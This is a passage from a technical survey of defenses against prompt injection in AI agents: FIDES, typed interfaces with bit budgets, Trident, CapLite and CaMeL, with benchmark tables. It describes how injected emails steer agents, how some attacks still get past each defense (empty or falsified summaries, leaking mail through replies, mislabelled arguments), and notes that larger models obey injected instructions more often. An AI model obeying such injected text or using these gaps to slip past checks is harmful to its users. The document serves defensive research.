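Any word in a model's context might influence its answer, so FIDES gives the answer the combined label of the whole context. Reading one email would therefore make every later decision untrusted. To avoid this, FIDES hides untrusted data in variables, as in Willison's design, and lets a quarantined model process them.

Two policies then protect the mailbox. The first allows consequential actions only if the model chose them in a trusted context, so it blocks any that the email could have influenced. The second allows data to go only to people permitted to read it. Even without the first policy, the second would stop the assistant from sending the mailbox to a stranger.

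FIDES restricts direct flows of data but does not enforce full noninterference, so someone who can see which tools the agent uses may still infer something about the data it read. Costa and colleagues considered full noninterference too restrictive because an agent that had read anything secret could hardly use a tool with publicly visible effects.

On AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent using GPT-4o, and none succeeded against FIDES with its policies on. With the policies off, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES, because the model could open a variable and read the injection. The policies also blocked legitimate work. The basic agent completed 98.8% of banking tasks without the policies. With them, it completed 37.5% and FIDES completed 52.5%. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is designed to prevent.

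### Counting influence in bits

A privileged model that receives no information from the email can't adapt its plan to it. A typed interface lets a little information through by accepting only answers from a fixed list. If the quarantined model must sort the email into one of eight categories, its answer carries at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, whatever the email contains. With *k* categories the limit is log₂ *k* bits, and the limits of successive calls add up. Ten calls with eight categories each carry up to 30 bits, because there are 8¹⁰, or about a billion, possible sequences of answers.

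Unlike an energy limit, this limit needs no noise, because the software rejects everything that is not on the list. A rejection can also carry information. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) gives the limit for such a checkpoint as log₂(|D| + 1) bits per message, where |D| is the number of permitted values and the 1 counts the rejection signal. For eight categories, the limit is 3.17 bits.

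In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025), Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues built three agents whose quarantined model could pass only integers, decimal numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a list. The table gives the share of tasks the agents completed when not under attack and the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Agent | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, typed interface | Attacks, undefended | Attacks, typed interface |
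|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar scheduling | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The shopping agent needs only two scores from 0 to 10 for each customer review, and the calendar agent needs only a list of time slots. A bug report is harder to reduce to such values, because much of what helps a programmer is in the description.

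Restricting data to certain types does not by itself limit how many bits get through. Jacob and colleagues argue that an integer cannot express a command, but a 64-bit integer can encode eight ordinary characters. They cap the length of lists to prevent anyone from smuggling in text this way. A strict limit also requires a range for every number. For example, a whole-number score from 0 to 10 passes at most log₂ 11 bits, or about 3.5.

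*Trident* (2026) turns this accounting into a theorem. Its monitor charges every answer that reaches the planning model to a budget of β bits, and every signal of success or failure that might depend on hidden data to a budget of σ bits. With the trusted inputs, the models' random choices and the user's own decisions held fixed, an attacker can then produce at most

2^(β+σ)

different sequences of visible actions. If both budgets are zero, there is only one possible sequence, and the plan satisfies noninterference.

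These limits are real but too loose to protect anything on their own. On tasks whose plan depends on untrusted text, the median run used 19 to 26 bits of the first budget and 5 to 10 of the second, depending on the model. A run that uses 19 and 5 allows up to 17 million sequences, and forwarding the mailbox takes only one bit. In the main tests, the budgets were so high that they never stopped a run, and *Trident* credits its results to hidden text, policy checks and user review.

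The policy determines what those bits can do. In an example from *Trident*, a user asks the agent to deal with a caterer's email and pay from the team account. The planning model receives 1 bit for whether the email contains an invoice and 1.58 bits for which of three known vendors sent it. The account number comes from the company's own records, and the policy caps the payment at $5,000. A malicious email can therefore cause a payment of up to $5,000 to one of three known vendors, but it can't redirect the money to the attacker.

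### CapLite: fixing the actions before reading

*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, November 2026) goes further and prevents untrusted text from choosing any action that changes something. The model must commit to every such action, called a write, before it reads any tool result. The model can leave some details blank and look them up later, but it can't add, replace or reorder writes.

A program then checks every argument that determines whom or what a write affects, such as a recipient, an amount or a file. The value must match one in the user's request exactly, so a request that mentions 100 does not authorize a payment of 1. If the value appears only in a tool result, the program asks the user to confirm it. Fixed rules derive the list of checked arguments from the tools' technical descriptions, so no model writes the policy.

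If the user asks the assistant to "summarize this email", the model commits to no writes, so no email can make the assistant forward the mailbox. If the request is "forward this email to my accountant", the assistant has to ask for the address because the user did not state it. CapLite can't handle "forward it only if it is an invoice" because its plans cannot branch on what the agent reads.

Xu and colleagues compared CapLite with four other defenses on AgentDojo, using 15 open models, 13 of which had between 1.7 and 12 billion parameters. The table gives averages over the models. The number of attacks is out of 13,935 attempts, and token counts include everything the models read and wrote per task.

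| Defense | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 50.2% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 40.6% | 676 | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 35.7% | 435 | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 34.9% | 214 | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 27.2% | 20 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0 | 17,100 |

The absence of successful attacks is expected from the design, because the check does not depend on how a model responds to an injection. CapLite still carried out at least one write in 24.4% of attacked tasks, so inaction alone does not explain the absence. Both of its rules contributed to this result. On eight of the models, removing the final check let 106 of 7,432 attacks succeed. Allowing the model to add writes after reading let 53 succeed, because some attackers' goals used only values that the user had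 mentioned.

Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT let through more attacks because they rely on the agent's own model to write the rules. The model writes a list of permissions in Progent, a graph of planned calls in IPIGuard, and a planned sequence of calls with constraints on their arguments in DRIFT. Software enforces these rules as written, even when they permit an attack. At least one attack got past Progent on 14 of the 15 models, past IPIGuard on 13 and past DRIFT on 11. Within the Qwen3 family, the attack success rate under Progent rose from 3.0% for the smallest model to 14.2% for the largest, probably because larger models follow injected instructions more often.

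CaMeL's model writes a program instead of a set of permissions, so its mistakes usually stop tasks from being completed rather than weaken security. With one model, 68% of the programs failed to run. Models that write programs reliably can do better with CaMeL than with CapLite. Gemma-4-12B completed 55.5% of attacked tasks with CaMeL and 42.0% with CapLite.

### Tasks that depend on untrusted text

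A plan made in advance fails when the next step has to come from untrusted content, such as an email. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes that two-model designs offer no solution when untrusted data specifies the required sequence of actions. *Trident* includes a benchmark for this problem, ReplanInject, in which untrusted content determines part of the plan in 43 of 45 tasks. The table gives the share of attacked tasks completed with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in that order.

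| Defense | AgentDojo tasks completed | ReplanInject tasks completed | ReplanInject attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.9%, 86.8% | 20.2%, 58.9% | 68.1%, 12.9% |
| CaMeL | 46.4%, 50.8% | 9.8%, 8.8% | 0%, 0% |
| FIDES | 26.8%, 39.1% | 5.1%, 3.3% | 0.1%, 0% |
| FIDES with approvals | 46.0%, 83.9% | 36.6%, 75.2% | 6.5%, 6.0% |
| Trident with approvals | 64.0%, 82.4% | 54.2%, 64.4% | 4.1%, 3.4% |

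In 574 of CaMeL's 1,215 ReplanInject runs with GPT-4.1, the policy denied a call that contained nothing from the attacker, solely because it depended on untrusted data. Approvals recover much of the lost utility by letting the user permit such calls, but the test granted every request automatically. If the user had rejected every request that showed the attacker's call, no ReplanInject attack would have succeeded against FIDES with approvals or against Trident. Real users would presumably reject some of these requests and approve others, especially when they face about one request per task.

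For a request such as "do what this email says", no policy can reliably separate the user's intention from the attacker's. Trident had its highest attack success rates on the three tasks of this kind, between 13.9% and 27.8% with automatic approval.

### What an attacker can still do

An attacker can still control the summary. Costa and colleagues point out that an email can instruct the quarantined model to produce an empty one. The summary could also include a made-up deadline or new bank account, and the user might act on it. One AgentDojo attack aims only to put a particular sentence in the agent's final answer. Xu and colleagues left its 20 cases out of their attack counts because it involves no write operation. In the example they describe, CapLite repeated the sentence.

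Permitted actions can also be harmful. If the policy allows either of two actions, one false bit can select the wrong one. CapLite's rules also allow the mailbox to be leaked. Suppose the user types the sender's address and asks the assistant to reply. The rules let the email influence which other messages the assistant reads and don't restrict the text of the reply, so the reply could quote those messages. FIDES could block this leak, because the sender is not on the list of people who may read them.

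Mistakes in a policy are harder to rule out. The only AgentDojo attack that succeeded against Trident with user review was an instruction to visit a web page, which a handwritten policy allowed without approval. In CapLite, an independent labelling of 79 tool arguments classed 17 as deciding who or what a write affects, but the automatic rules treated those 17 as dates, times or settings. An injection may therefore be able to move a meeting, although it cannot change who is invited.

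The enforcing code can be wrong too. Trident's security theorems have machine-checked proofs, and a program verifier checked selected parts of the working code. The proofs still assume that tools behave as described and that the labels on trusted sources are correct.

### The four tests

External enforcement does much better than activation bounds on the tests for a privilege boundary, although it depends on different assumptions.

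| Test | Bounds on activations | Enforcement outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Covers everything the attacker can write | Rarely; the limits that do are too loose | Yes, for any wording or length |
| Smaller than the decision's margin | Not for large language models | Needs no margin, because a forbidden call fails however high its score |
| Deterministic | Yes for gain and interval bounds, no for random noise | Yes for the check, no for a person's approval |
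| Holds for the deployed model | Proven mainly for small research models | Holds for any model, if the labels, policy and code are correct |

Replacing or compressing the model does not invalidate an external check, and the impossibility results for learned separation do not apply to it.

### Where bounds could help

Bounds could protect the quarantined model's answer, which external enforcement leaves unprotected. A typed interface reduces a long email to a small decision, such as "invoice" or "not an invoice", which resembles the classification tasks that certificates already cover. For example, a vote over masked copies of a 400-token email could certify the answer against six replaced tokens. An incomplete certificate would matter little, because the policy would still protect the mailbox.

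This would help most when an attacker controls only part of the text, such as one comment on a page, rather than a whole email. The shopping agent built by Jacob and colleagues already has a simple bound of this kind. It uses the median review score, so changing one of nine reviews can move the result no further than the next score above or below the original median.

Bounds might also make labels less strict. FIDES treats a whole context as untrusted because it cannot tell how much a particular passage matters. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, estimate this from the model's local gain. They imagine adding small random changes of variance τ to the passage's embeddings and calculate how much the next token would reveal about those changes:

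½ log₂ det(I + τAAᵀ)

The matrix *A* describes how the model's output responds to a small change in each direction. If the output responds in only one direction, with a local gain of *s*, the formula becomes ½ log₂(1 + τs²), so τs² = 3 gives 1 bit and τs² = 15 gives 2 bits. A proven limit on gain would therefore limit the number of bits. In one example, a job applicant's CV contained an instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000. The instruction contributed 82 bits to the agent's recommendation, compared with 27 for the employer's criteria.

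Štorek and colleagues have a machine-checked proof that their measure does not underestimate the flow, but only for sufficiently small changes around one fixed prompt. Replacing a word is usually a much larger change. The method missed very few attacks in tests, so it is useful as an alarm. A second model can then judge whether a strong influence is legitimate. FIDES could treat a context as trusted after the model has read an email only if the bound held for every email the sender could have written.
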